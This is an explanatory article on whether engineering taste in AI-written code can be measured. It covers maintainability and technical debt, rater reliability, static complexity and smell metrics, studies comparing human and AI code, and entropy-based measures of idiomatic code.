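# Can engineering taste in AI-written software be measured?

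## What engineering taste means and what measuring it would require

Engineering taste is the ability to tell well-made code from code that merely works. AI systems now write a great deal of code that passes its tests, but engineers who read it still complain that it repeats the same logic in several places, contains layers that serve no purpose, and departs from the project's conventions. Measuring taste would mean turning complaints like these into numbers that other people can reproduce and that reflect real properties of the code.

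Much of this code comes from coding agents, AI systems that read a code repository, edit files and run tests to complete a task with little or no human help. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes to a project. In code review, other developers read the changes, comment on them and ask for revisions. A maintainer, a person responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers about their work. When a PR contains a lot of AI-generated code, 57% said they pay more attention to needless size or complexity, and only 7% said they review it roughly as they would any other PR.

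The standard benchmarks for coding agents don't include this kind of scrutiny. The best known, SWE-bench, consists of past issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. A program then runs the tests that came with the real fix, plus older tests that should still pass, and the agent gets credit if they all pass, without anyone reading the patch. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) object that two later versions, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, test only functional correctness, meaning whether the code does what the task asked. They work at Cognition, which makes a coding agent, and FrontierCode is their own benchmark. Open-source maintainers write its grading criteria. One of its tasks shows what a test suite can miss.

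### Two patches that print the same warning

The task comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. It calls for a small helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints the prefix `warning:` and hands back the standard error stream, the channel on which command-line programs report problems. Every warning in the codebase is supposed to go through the helper. Some warnings run over several lines, and for those the maintainer wanted one call with the lines chained onto it. With the messages shortened, that looks like this:

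```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently produced this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr     << "second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s standard error stream. Writing to it directly avoids printing the prefix twice, which a second call to the helper would have done. Both patches are functionally correct. They write the same text to the same place, so a test that captures the output gives the same result for both.

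Suppose someone later changes the helper to send warnings to a log file. The first version would send the whole message there, but the second would send only the first line and leave the rest on the terminal, everywhere in the codebase that a warning has more than one line. Lu and colleagues say the second version bakes in the assumption that `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` are the same stream. The maintainer treated this as grounds to refuse the merge.

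Maintainability concerns the extra work that the second version would cause. A programmer exercises design judgment earlier, when deciding that only the helper should set where warnings go, because that tends to change. Idiomatic code follows custom. Experienced C++ programmers chain output onto a stream, and in this project they use the helper for warnings once it exists.

All three considerations favour the first patch here, which makes them easy to conflate, but they can also conflict. An agent that copies a project's customary pattern writes idiomatic code, but it also makes the project harder to maintain if the team has spent two years trying to remove that pattern. A cleaner structure that nobody on the team recognises can make the project easier to maintain, but it isn't idiomatic. Anyone who combines these properties into a single "quality score" has to decide how to weigh them and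 should explain the weighting.

### Maintainability, debt and complexity

The usual definition of maintainability comes from ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, quote its 2011 edition, which defines maintainability as the "degree of effectiveness and efficiency" with which people can modify a system to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new surroundings and requirements. The standard lists five sub-qualities. Modularity is how little a change to one part affects the others, and reusability is how easily a part can be used elsewhere. Analyzability is how easily someone can work out what a change would affect, modifiability is how safely they can make the change, and testability is how easily they can check it. The `std::cerr` patch does worst on modularity and analyzability. It doesn't visibly harm testability,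 since the same tests run equally well on either version.

This definition is about modifying code, but it doesn't specify who makes the modifications or which ones they attempt. A file's maintainability depends on both. The next editor may now be an AI agent rather than a person. Borg and colleagues take the position that, for the foreseeable future, human developers must remain able to change code by hand, whoever or whatever wrote it. Anyone who rejects that premise needs to measure how well agents can modify the code, and the results could differ from those for human developers.

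Technical debt is the companion idea. Avgeriou and colleagues (2016), whom Borg and colleagues also quote, define it as "design or implementation constructs that are expedient in the short term" but that make later changes harder or impossible. The definition calls the liability "actual or contingent", and "contingent" fits the warning messages well, because those stray lines create extra work only if somebody changes the helper, which may never happen.

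Neither definition specifies what a programmer should avoid. For that, many engineers turn to John Ousterhout, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote *A Philosophy of Software Design*. He wants programmers to avoid complexity, which the book, as quoted in *lessons from john ousterhout*, defines as "anything related to the structure of a software system" that makes the system hard to understand and modify. The summary *'A Philosophy of Software Design' by John Ousterhout* (2025) lists three effects by which to recognise it. Change amplification means that a seemingly small change requires edits in many places. Cognitive load is the amount a developer has to learn before starting. Unknown unknowns, the worst of the three, mean that the developer cannot tell what there is to find out. A reader's notes, also titled *A Philosophy of Software Design*, trace these effects to dependencies, where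 nobody can understand or modify a piece of code in isolation, and obscurity, where important information is not obvious.

The second patch has both causes. Each stray line depends on the helper's choice of stream, and nothing in the code records that dependency. A maintainer who edits `LOG_WARNING()` has no reason to look for uses of `std::cerr`, so the patch creates an unknown unknown as well as change amplification.

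Ousterhout also weights complexity by exposure. If part $p$ of a system has complexity $c_p$, and developers spend a share $t_p$ of their time in it, the complexity of the whole is

$$C = \sum_p c_p \, t_p$$

An ugly module that nobody opens adds almost nothing. The $t_p$ are facts about the team and its plans, so no analysis of the source text alone will recover them.

This is about as good a working definition as the field has of what design judgment avoids, but it depends on the reader. The 2025 summary includes the line, "If other developers think your code is complex, then it is." One reader objects in their notes that this is subjective, because a junior engineer may find a sound project hard to follow, and some tasks are hard however well the code is structured. A study can partly address this by keeping the reader and the task the same and varying only the code. Disagreement among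 experts is harder to remove. Ousterhout (2025), in *APOSD vs. Clean Code*, reports "significant disagreements" with the design advice of Robert Martin, whose *Clean Code* is among the most widely read books on the subject. A rater trained on Ousterhout's book and one trained on Martin's could score the same file differently, even if both were careful.

### What developers object to

Developers' complaints about AI-generated code are now fairly well catalogued. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) identifies 87 types of quality issue, which go well beyond functional bugs. The researchers searched GitHub for commits (saved changes) whose messages explicitly attribute a fix to AI-generated code, then read the 914 matches by hand to remove false positives and classify the rest. They did the same with 299 conversations that developers had shared, in which the AI tool had apparently made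 a mistake. They then interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers to check and extend the list.

The catalogue's eighty-seven types of issue count against the idea that a single number could capture taste. But its method is biased, because it includes an issue only if a developer noticed it, blamed the AI and said so in writing. The `std::cerr` lines could go unnoticed in a project for years. The catalogue also doesn't give the rate at which each type occurs or show that human authors do better.

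Complaints about how code is built are not new. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites classic studies of human-written code in which roughly 75% of review comments concerned maintainability, such as readability, naming and structure, and the rest concerned functional defects. Poor fit with the surrounding project may be more particular to AI. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a study of practitioners' concerns, "context misalignment", meaning generated code that overlooks the project's requirements, has a count of 23, slightly ahead of incorrect or fabricated output at 20. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews literature with a similar finding, that projects often merge agents' PRs but people first have to fix them, frequently to meet project-specific standards.

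### What a measurement needs

A measurement starts with an operational definition, a procedure that a stranger could follow to get a result. "Is this code clean?" is too vague to qualify, but a reviewer or a program can answer "Does every line of a multi-line warning go through a single call to the helper?" in seconds. That second question is narrow, though. It is useless in any project without a `LOG_WARNING()` helper, and a patch can satisfy it and still be bad in every other way. Most of the difficulty in measuring taste comes from writing questions that are precise enough to answer and still general enough to matter.

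Next comes reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. Raw agreement overstates it. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 pull requests and each approve 70. They both approve 55, both reject 15 and split on the other 30, so they agree 70% of the time, which sounds respectable. But two people who approved 70% of changes at random, without reading any, would both approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and so agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually fill:

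$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.29$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.29 is poor. Kappa also depends on the approval rate. If both reviewers had approved half the changes, the same 70% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.40, so there is reason to be cautious when comparing kappas across studies.

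Low reliability also limits how strongly a reviewer's verdict can correlate with anything else, such as later maintenance cost. In this example, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between the two reviewers' verdicts. On the standard assumption that their errors are independent, the correlation between one reviewer's verdict and another measure can be no higher than about the square root of 0.29, or 0.53. Averaging the verdicts of five such reviewers would raise the reliability to about 0.67 and the maximum correlation to about 0.82. A study may therefore find only a weak link between expert opinion and later trouble because it used too few experts.

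Software teams already take these precautions in some cases. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) sorts the warnings of code-checking tools into categories. Two annotators independently label a validation sample, and domain experts review the final mapping. The paper also keeps the warnings separate from later outcomes, such as review comments, review delays and reverted changes. This separation matters because a score that already includes reverts cannot show that bad code gets reverted.

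A reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing. A program that counts lines, for example, gives the same answer every time. Validity, the degree to which a measurement tracks the property it is meant to measure, needs separate evidence. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a piece of code. The count indicates structural complexity, but nobody has validated it as a measure of how hard the code is to maintain, and AI-generated code can score well on such indicators while people still struggle to understand or extend it. The obvious test of validity is to score code, track what happens to it, and check whether the scores predicted the outcome. That requires a way to measure the outcome. Börstler, Bennin and colleagues interviewed 34 professional developers, programming teachers and students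 about code quality, and note that the field has no commonly accepted measures.

One way to measure taste is to have experts rate the code. An expert who knows the project can consider things that no formula includes, such as which modules are due for replacement. Sebastian (2026), who was looking for a measure of code sloppiness for the software company Earendil, writes in *If coding is solved, what now?* that human judges are the best option in principle, but that engineers vary enormously in quality and don't have time to grade enough code for large benchmarks or for training AI. A language model could grade code from 1 to 10 instead, but in Sebastian's experience this is "basically equivalent to a random number generator". Even a reliable panel of experts can only give opinions about how future work on the code will go, not a record of how it went.

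Later defects are such a record, and they do not depend on anyone's preferences. But they can result from plain mistakes as well as poor design, and the number that surface depends on how many people use the code and how often developers change it. A poorly designed module that is rarely used or changed can have no recorded defects. The `std::cerr` patch, for example, would show none until the helper changed.

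The effort needed for later changes comes closest to the ISO definition. Borg and colleagues treat the time a new developer needs to complete a modification as a useful proxy for maintainability, reasoning that more maintainable code should take less effort to evolve. It is a proxy because each trial samples one developer and one change. The two patches would take the same effort to extend if the change were a new warning message, but not if it were the log file. Maintainability covers all the changes that might plausibly be needed, most of which never will be, so researchers can observe only a small sample of them and have to argue that it is representative.

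### Tacit skill or forecast

Some engineers doubt that taste can be measured at all, because they think people exercise it without being able to explain it. In *What is "good taste" in software engineering?*, Goedecke separates taste from technical skill. He argues that people build skill through study and repetition, while taste develops "in a more mysterious way", and that a person can have either without the other. *Code Taste and Insecure Achievers* (2025) quotes his definition of taste as the ability to adopt the engineering values that suit the current project. By that definition, whether a choice shows taste depends on the project. Speed may deserve priority in one system and readability in another, so a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) that fixes the priorities in advance doesn't measure the ability to choose them.

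Calçado (2026), in *Every Trick in the Book*, illustrates the point about context with an agent that needs to fetch something over the network and writes a bare `urlopen()` call, the simplest thing that works. That may be all the project needs. But if the team has already built a hardened HTTP client in a module the agent never found, the bare call may open a security hole or, because it has no timeout, leave connections hanging. The line of code is the same in both cases, so a grader who sees only that line cannot tell whether it was a good choice.

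Calçado does not think taste is a mystery, however. Architects of buildings have held since Vitruvius that it comes from study and practice, and on this account the instructions engineers leave for their agents are taste written down for one setting. The FrontierCode maintainers did something similar when they turned their own standards into grading criteria, which took more than 40 hours per task. So at least some of this knowledge can be written down. How much of it cannot be written down is an open question, and the answer affects how much any rubric can capture.

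The rival view is that a judgment of taste is a forecast. A reviewer who turns down the `std::cerr` patch is predicting that the helper will change and that the stray lines will then cause trouble. The definition of technical debt is also about the future, since it concerns how much effort later changes will take. Doernenburg (2026) looks ahead too, arguing in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* that internal quality matters because development cannot keep up a sustainable pace over years without it. In a reply to Tellman's *The Agile approach to software design* (2025), Ousterhout gives a reason to judge early: complexity, like entropy, tends only to increase, and it is extremely difficult to reduce once it is there.

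One can write down the stakes of a forecast. If chaining the lines properly takes an extra minute, and a maintainer who later redirects the warnings would lose an hour to the stray ones, the extra minute is worth spending whenever the chance of that change is above one in sixty. Both figures are invented, but a team could estimate real ones from its own history. A preference that never affects the time or effort anything takes, such as where to put a brace once a formatter settles the matter, drops out of the calculation, and people who hold the forecast view would say it was never a matter of quality.

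Checking a reviewer's record on such forecasts requires many cases, because one outcome proves little about a claim of probability. A project also merges only one version of each patch, so nobody sees how much work the other would have caused. The patches that reviewers like least never enter the codebase, so forecasts about them are never tested. An experiment can get around the last two problems by giving each version to different people and asking them all to make the same change. But the experimenter has to choose that change, and has to measure in an afternoon difficulties that might take three years to appear.

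The two views conflict less than they seem to. One is mainly about how engineers form a judgment, and the other is about what the judgment refers to. A forecaster who cannot explain a forecast can still be scored on it. Judgments that depend on context can also be scored, but the scoring has to use changes that the particular project was likely to need, and anyone who builds a benchmark from other people's repositories has to guess what those were.

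## Complexity, duplication and code-smell scores

A static metric is a number that a program computes from the text or structure of code without running it. Static metrics don't require a panel of experts or a guess about which changes a project will need. They are almost perfectly reliable, but it is much less certain that they are valid measures of taste.

### Four scores for one function

This Python function works out a delivery charge:

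```python
def shipping_fee(order):
    if order.is_digital:
        return 0
    if order.total >= FREE_SHIPPING_MINIMUM:
        return 0
    if order.is_express:
        return EXPRESS_FEE
    return STANDARD_FEE
```

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. For a function like this one, it equals the number of decision points plus one. This function has three `if` statements, so its score is 4. Many tools also count each `and` and `or` inside a condition as a decision.

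Another programmer might write the same rules like this:

```python
def shipping_fee(order):
    fee = 0
    if not order.is_digital:
        if order.total < 50:
            if order.is_express:
                fee = 15
            else:
                fee = 5
    return fee
```

If the constants in the flat version are 50, 15 and 5, the two versions charge the same fee for any given order. The nested version also has three `if` statements, so it too scores 4. But a reader who reaches the innermost `if` in the nested version has to remember two earlier conditions, then work out which orders keep the initial fee of zero because they skip every later assignment.

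SonarSource, which makes the code checker SonarQube, designed cognitive complexity to reflect this kind of difference. Each `if`, loop or `catch` adds one point, plus one more for every level of nesting around it. An `else` always adds one point. The flat version scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the nested version scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7. SonarQube's default limit for a function is 15.

Halstead volume, from the 1970s, takes no account of structure and treats code as a string of symbols. If $N$ is the total number of operators and operands, and $\eta$ is the number of distinct ones, then

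$$V = N \log_2 \eta$$

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) counts keywords and punctuation as operators, and names and literal values as operands. By that convention, the flat version has 31 symbols, 17 of them distinct, which gives a volume of 127. The nested version has 37 symbols, 21 of them distinct, which gives a volume of 163.

The Maintainability Index combines volume, cyclomatic complexity $G$ and the number of lines $L$. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister fitted the original coefficients in the early 1990s to engineers' ratings of a small set of Hewlett-Packard systems. Microsoft later rescaled the formula to run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning easier maintenance:

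$$MI = \frac{100}{171}\left(171 - 5.2 \ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2 \ln L\right)$$

| | Cyclomatic | Cognitive | Halstead volume | Maintainability Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat version | 4 | 3 | 127 | 65 |
| Nested version | 4 | 7 | 163 | 63 |
| Flat version without the `is_digital` check | 3 | 2 | 96 | 69 |

The function in the bottom row has the best score in every column even though it charges postage on cheap downloads. Deleting the check raises the Maintainability Index by nearly four points, about twice as much as simplifying the nested version does.

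The four scores also miss duplicated constants. If someone replaces `FREE_SHIPPING_MINIMUM` in the flat version with the number 50, all four scores stay the same, because one operand has replaced another. But if the checkout page and the confirmation email each contain their own 50, whoever raises the threshold has to find and change all three. Ousterhout calls this change amplification. A score for one function misses it because it depends on how several files relate to one another.

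### Duplication, smells and CodeHealth

A typical duplication detector, such as the Copy/Paste Detector in the Java checker PMD, searches across files for runs of identical tokens longer than a set minimum. A tool can then report what share of a project's lines fall inside such runs. Renaming a few variables defeats exact matching unless the detector first replaces names with placeholders. Neither method finds two functions that do the same job with different code, or shows whether two matching blocks express one decision or two that currently happen to look alike.

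In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case of harmful duplication. They used Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, to generate a Chinese vocabulary app. One of its Java files contains six methods for making easy, medium and hard quizzes, with about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones. Anyone fixing a bug in the quiz logic has to fix it in three places. Each method's complexity score is calculated from that method alone, so it doesn't reflect the duplication.

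Duplication is one of many code smells, patterns that programmers associate with trouble in later changes. Some detectors apply thresholds to metrics, such as a maximum method length. Others match patterns, such as an empty `catch` block or an unexplained number like the 50 above. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) point out in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* that the thresholds are arbitrary, and that Kent Beck and Martin Fowler, who introduced the idea, meant smells as hints for a person to judge. In Li and colleagues' study of five coding assistants, which Paul and colleagues review, both annotators confirmed only 62.7% of a sample of smell warnings, and 11.0% were false positives.

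CodeScene, a commercial tool, gives each file a CodeHealth score from 1 to 10, which more than 25 kinds of code smell can lower. These include large methods, complex methods, duplicated code, "bumpy roads" (functions with several separate chunks of nested conditions) and "primitive obsession" (passing plain numbers and strings around where a dedicated type could include its own checks). The exact weighting is proprietary, so people outside the company can't calculate a score by hand, as they can with the Maintainability Index. Research involving CodeScene has linked low scores to defects and slower work.

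CodeScene also reports the health of a project's "hotspots", the files that developers change most often. This is close to Ousterhout's rule of weighting complexity by the time people spend in each part. But the weights come from the project's history, so a newly generated project has none.

### Size and understanding

Long code has more branches, more symbols and more room for mistakes than short code, so almost any count will correlate with faults. In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001) tested how much of design metrics' apparent success at predicting faults comes from size alone. They recorded which classes in a large C++ telecommunications framework had contained a fault that caused a failure in the field. As in earlier studies, standard measures of class design, such as coupling (how many other classes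 a class depends on), were associated with the faulty classes. None of the metrics they studied remained associated with faults once they controlled for class size.

In a 2003 comment on the paper, William Evanco objected that size is not a true confounder because it does not causally precede the design properties. The objection has some force. A class may be long because its author gave it five jobs, and controlling for length then hides part of the harm done by the bad design. The 2001 result therefore doesn't prove that design is irrelevant to faults, but it does mean that a metric has to predict faults better than a line count does before anyone can credit it with measuring design.

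Improta and colleagues report a similar sharp drop in newer data. In human-written Java, the number of PMD warnings had a correlation of about 0.49 with cyclomatic complexity and −0.51 with the Maintainability Index. With code size held constant, these shrank to 0.13 and −0.01. Warning counts are much weaker evidence than faults in the field. Still, some PMD warnings are for high complexity, which should have strengthened the correlations.

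In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2021) tested whether metrics predict how well developers understand code, rather than whether it has faults. Developers read Java methods, reported whether they understood them, and answered questions that tested their understanding. The study compared 444 evaluations from 63 developers with 121 metrics covering the code, its documentation and the developers' backgrounds. No single metric captured understandability. Models that combined several metrics did somewhat better, but not well enough for practical use.

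Cognitive complexity has a better record. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets from earlier experiments. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it as harder to understand. Results were mixed for whether they answered questions about the code correctly, and for physiological measures.

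These two findings are compatible, because an average association across hundreds of snippets can be real and still be too weak to show whether one particular method is hard to follow. A team could reasonably look at a function because its cognitive complexity is 37, but it can learn very little from the difference between a score of 6 and a score of 9.

### Human and AI code

The largest comparisons of human and AI code use these metrics and warnings. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took more than 500,000 human-written functions from open-source projects and compared each with versions that three AI models wrote from its docstring, the short description programmers attach to a function.

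Cotroneo and colleagues report that the AI code was "generally simpler and more repetitive", and that the human code had "a higher concentration of maintainability issues". Secondary accounts often wrongly cite this study as showing that AI code is less maintainable, perhaps because the AI code did worse on security.

Other comparisons had mixed results. Paul and colleagues found 63% more smells in AI-written Java than in human reference solutions. In *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?*, Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026) mostly found fewer smells per thousand lines in AI-written programs than in students' work, but the AI-written programs were divided into classes less well. Improta and colleagues, the same three researchers who ran the 2025 study, reuse its Python and Java functions, so their similar results on those functions do not independently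 confirm its findings.

| Study | AI models | Languages | Sample | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotroneo and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder | Python, Java | 507,044 functions, each in one human and three AI versions | Open-source functions |
| Improta and colleagues | The same, but with gpt-oss-20B in place of ChatGPT for C | Python, Java, C | 787,562 functions, each in one human and three AI versions | Open-source functions |
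| Paul and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Falcon-7B | Java | 1,000 tasks | Textbook and Stack Overflow solutions |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | Java | 795 AI versions of one board game | 93 student projects from 2021 and 57 from 2024 |
| Kashif and colleagues | Cursor, with automatic choice of model | JavaScript, Java, Python, PHP | 10 projects, 169,646 lines | None |

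### One rule and one denominator

The 2025 Python results show how easily a ranking can change. The checker Pylint raised 429,247 warnings on the human functions and 185,110 on ChatGPT's. But 202,259 of the human warnings came from one rule, which flags code that accesses a name beginning with an underscore from outside its class. Python programmers treat such names as private by convention, and Cotroneo and colleagues note that large projects often break the convention on purpose.

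The human functions were also longer, averaging 12.72 lines against 6.89 for ChatGPT. The human code had about 118 warnings per thousand lines, and ChatGPT's had 94. Without the underscore rule, one of the 350 rules the researchers had switched on, the human code had fewer warnings, at about 63 per thousand lines against 91 for ChatGPT's.

The Java results depend just as much on whether warnings are counted in total or per line. Qwen's functions had the fewest warnings in total, and ChatGPT's also had fewer than the human ones. But the human functions had the fewest per thousand lines, about 68, compared with 86 for ChatGPT, 90 for Qwen and 163 for DeepSeek.

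Counting per line favours long-winded code. Counting per function is fairer if both versions do the same job, but the researchers didn't run the generated functions to check that they did. The models never saw the class around a function or the code that called it. Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are short largely because they leave out error handling, edge cases and checks on parameters. If so, much of their simplicity comes from missing necessary behaviour, as with the `shipping_fee` function that didn't handle downloads.

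In the 2026 data, the AI functions scored 7 to 10 points higher than the human ones on the Maintainability Index in all three languages. Improta and colleagues don't interpret this as better engineering, because shorter functions automatically score higher. When the Python averages are put into the formula, the difference in line count alone accounts for about 70% of the Python gap.

### What the models were given

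The prompts probably caused some of the warnings on AI code. The most common warning in the models' Python was for an unused argument, a parameter that the function never uses. Qwen's code had about 213,000 of these warnings and DeepSeek's had 112,000. Both models were given the human author's signature, the line that lists a function's parameters, and had to write a body to fit it without seeing the surrounding program. ChatGPT's functions came from an older dataset built from docstrings, and they had only 33,000 such warnings, not far above the 27,000 in human code. Differences between the models could also explain some of the gap.

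In C, the most common warning for the human code, gpt-oss and Qwen is about neighbouring parameters of the same type, which a caller could easily swap by mistake. All three models had to use the function signature provided, so counting this warning against them mostly grades a choice that a person had already made.

Most of these models are also old. To check a newer one, Improta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and got warnings of possible defects on about two thirds of them. The tasks came from a set they had selected for being prone to such issues. The result shows that a recent model still triggers the rules, but not that it does so more often than people.

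### Formatting rules and short answers

The smell study by Paul and colleagues seems to contradict the 2025 comparison because the two counted different things. Cotroneo and colleagues switched off the rules on naming, formatting and documentation, while Paul and colleagues kept many of them, so a tab character, a misplaced brace or a missing documentation comment each counted as a smell. They grouped these with dead code and overlong methods as implementation smells. The AI code had 73% more implementation smells than the reference solutions, and 21% more design smells, such as classes with tangled dependencies.

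They also counted violations per solution. In earlier work on the same benchmark, the group had found ChatGPT's code more complex than the reference solutions, the reverse of the pattern in the open-source functions. The different baselines may explain the reversal. A function from a mature project has accumulated years of special cases, while a textbook or Stack Overflow answer usually shows one idea as briefly as possible. An AI solution of middling length would therefore look compact or bloated depending on which it was compared with.

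The smell counts may be misleading because they don't measure whether a program does its task, so a weak model that writes little could score well. Falcon-7B, a small open model, had the smallest excess of smells, at 42%, and Codex, a model built for programming, had the largest, at 85%.

### Whole programs

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of missing behaviour by keeping only programs that passed all 19 tests. The programs were Java implementations of the board game Kalah, an assignment from a postgraduate course on maintainability. The AI models had up to five attempts at repair. The comparison with students used the most detailed of three prompts, which asked for small classes built around the concepts in the game's requirements.

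Even then, the AI programs had fewer classes and more of their code in the largest one. The largest class held 31% of the lines in the median student project from 2021, while the medians for the AI programs ranged from 41% to 52%. The researchers also checked whether six concepts from the requirements had their own classes: board, game, player, pit, house and store. The median 2021 project had classes for five of them, while the AI medians were two or three. GPT-5.4 never created a class for a house or a store, although 78% of the 2021 students had one for houses and 70% had one for stores.

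Zhang and colleagues call this oversimplification. Their evidence that responsibilities are bunched together is good, but the concept count depends on a view of design that not everyone holds. Storing the board as a plain array of numbers is a defensible way to write Kalah, and Ousterhout, who prefers a few deep modules to many shallow ones, might not object to leaving out the `House` class. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask anyone to modify the programs, so their results can't show whether the missing classes would have helped.

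The 2024 students, who had access to AI tools, fell between the two groups on many measures. Their projects had fewer of the six concepts and more code smells per thousand lines than the 2021 projects. Nobody recorded which students used AI, and the 2021 and 2024 students may have differed in other ways.

The study's cohesion metric failed on some of the same data. For each field, a piece of data that a class stores, the metric measures the share of the class's methods that don't use it. Zero is the best possible score. When the prompt gave no advice about design, Gemini 3.1 Pro typically put the whole game into a single class. These one-class programs had a median cohesion score of zero, but they also had a median of 425 smells per thousand lines. On inspection, the researchers found that the model's classes tended to have few fields because it kept much of the data in local variables, which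 left the metric with little or nothing to count.

Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on the scores. Adding one sentence that asked for a clear object-oriented design cut GPT-5.4's median from 71 to 20 smells per thousand lines. Any comparison of smells in AI and human code therefore depends on the prompt the AI was given.

### Two checkers on the same projects

The ten Cursor projects are the closest of these samples to complete applications, at 8,594 to 28,505 lines each. One of the researchers directed Cursor feature by feature and wrote no code by hand. In manual checks, an average of 91% of the requirements worked. CodeScene reported 1,305 issues, most often duplication (383) and complex methods (377). A study of isolated functions could not have found the duplicated quiz code, because the copies are in different functions. But Kashif and colleagues had no human projects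 for comparison, so their counts don't show that a human team would have done better.

Their study is more informative about the tools. SonarQube reported 4,805 issues on the same projects, and the researchers discarded 1,612 as false positives. Some of these flagged underscores in class names in a WordPress plugin, where WordPress's documentation recommends them. Of the remaining 3,193, only 133 overlapped with CodeScene's findings, partly because CodeScene looks mainly at the structure of methods and files, while SonarQube also checks many small points of language and framework practice.

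The two tools also rank the ten projects differently by issues per thousand lines, and the correlation between their rankings is only about 0.35. SonarQube finds about 39 issues per thousand lines in the blog website and about 9 in the CV builder, while CodeScene finds about 8 in each.

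## Measures of idiomatic code

Programmers use "idiomatic" both for code that follows the general usage of its language and for code that follows the conventions of its project. The two sometimes conflict. PEP 8, Python's official style guide, recommends lowercase function names with words separated by underscores. But `unittest`, the testing library that comes with Python, took its design from Java and has names like `assertEqual`. In Python 3.10, its developers added a check that a piece of code logs nothing and named it `assertNoLogs`. A tool that enforces Python's usual naming would require `assert_no_logs`, which would look out of place beside the library's other assertions. PEP 8 accepts mixed case where it is already the prevailing style.

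Any measure of idiom has to compare code with either a list of rules or a collection of existing code, and the choice of comparison can reverse the result.

### Code as predictable text

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) argues that most code, like most of what people say, is much simpler and more repetitive than the language allows, so a statistical language model can predict it. Such a model estimates how likely each token (a name, keyword or symbol) is, given the tokens before it. The simplest kind, an n-gram model, bases its estimate on only the previous few tokens and how often each token followed them in its training code.

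Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts a piece of code. For $N$ tokens, where $h_i$ stands for the tokens before token $t_i$,

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(t_i \mid h_i)$$

The result is in bits per token, and lower means more predictable. Take this line from Netty, a Java networking library, with invented probabilities:

| Token | `terminationFuture` | `.` | `trySuccess` | `(` | `null` | `)` | `;` |
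|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 6 bits over 7 tokens, so $H$ is about 0.86. If the programmer writes `setSuccess` instead, and the model gives that name a probability of 1/1024, that token contributes 10 bits rather than 2, and $H$ rises to 14/7 = 2.

The mistake in this example is a real one that Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) describe in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*. Netty's developers had called `setSuccess` where they needed `trySuccess`, which appeared three times earlier in the same file. With a real model, the fix lowered the line's entropy from 5.96 bits to 1.34.

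The researchers collected 8,296 bug-fixing commits from ten Java projects and compared the entropy of the lines that the fixes removed with that of other lines. In commits that removed at most two lines from a file, the buggy lines averaged 1.67 to 1.80 bits higher, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.26 standard deviations when fixes of up to 30 lines were included. If the scores were normally distributed, a random buggy line would have higher entropy than a random non-buggy line about 65% of the time for the small fixes and 57% for the wider set, compared with 50% by chance.

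Entropy is a real signal of bugs, but a weak one for judging any particular line. A reviewer who could read only 5% of the code would do 17% better at finding bugs by starting with the highest-entropy lines than by choosing lines at random. After Ray and colleagues adjusted for the type of statement and how often that type had contained bugs, the method did more than twice as well as random and about as well as the bug finders PMD and FindBugs.

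One failure is more informative for a study of taste. A developer copied a statement about `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change it to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line was highly predictable because the project already contained it, and correcting it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits.

### Learning one project's habits

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) applied the same idea to unwritten conventions. Its tool, Naturalize, trains a model on a project's files. To check a variable name, it collects other names that appear in similar surroundings elsewhere in the project, tries each in place of the original, and compares the scores. It suggests a change only if the improvement passes a threshold.

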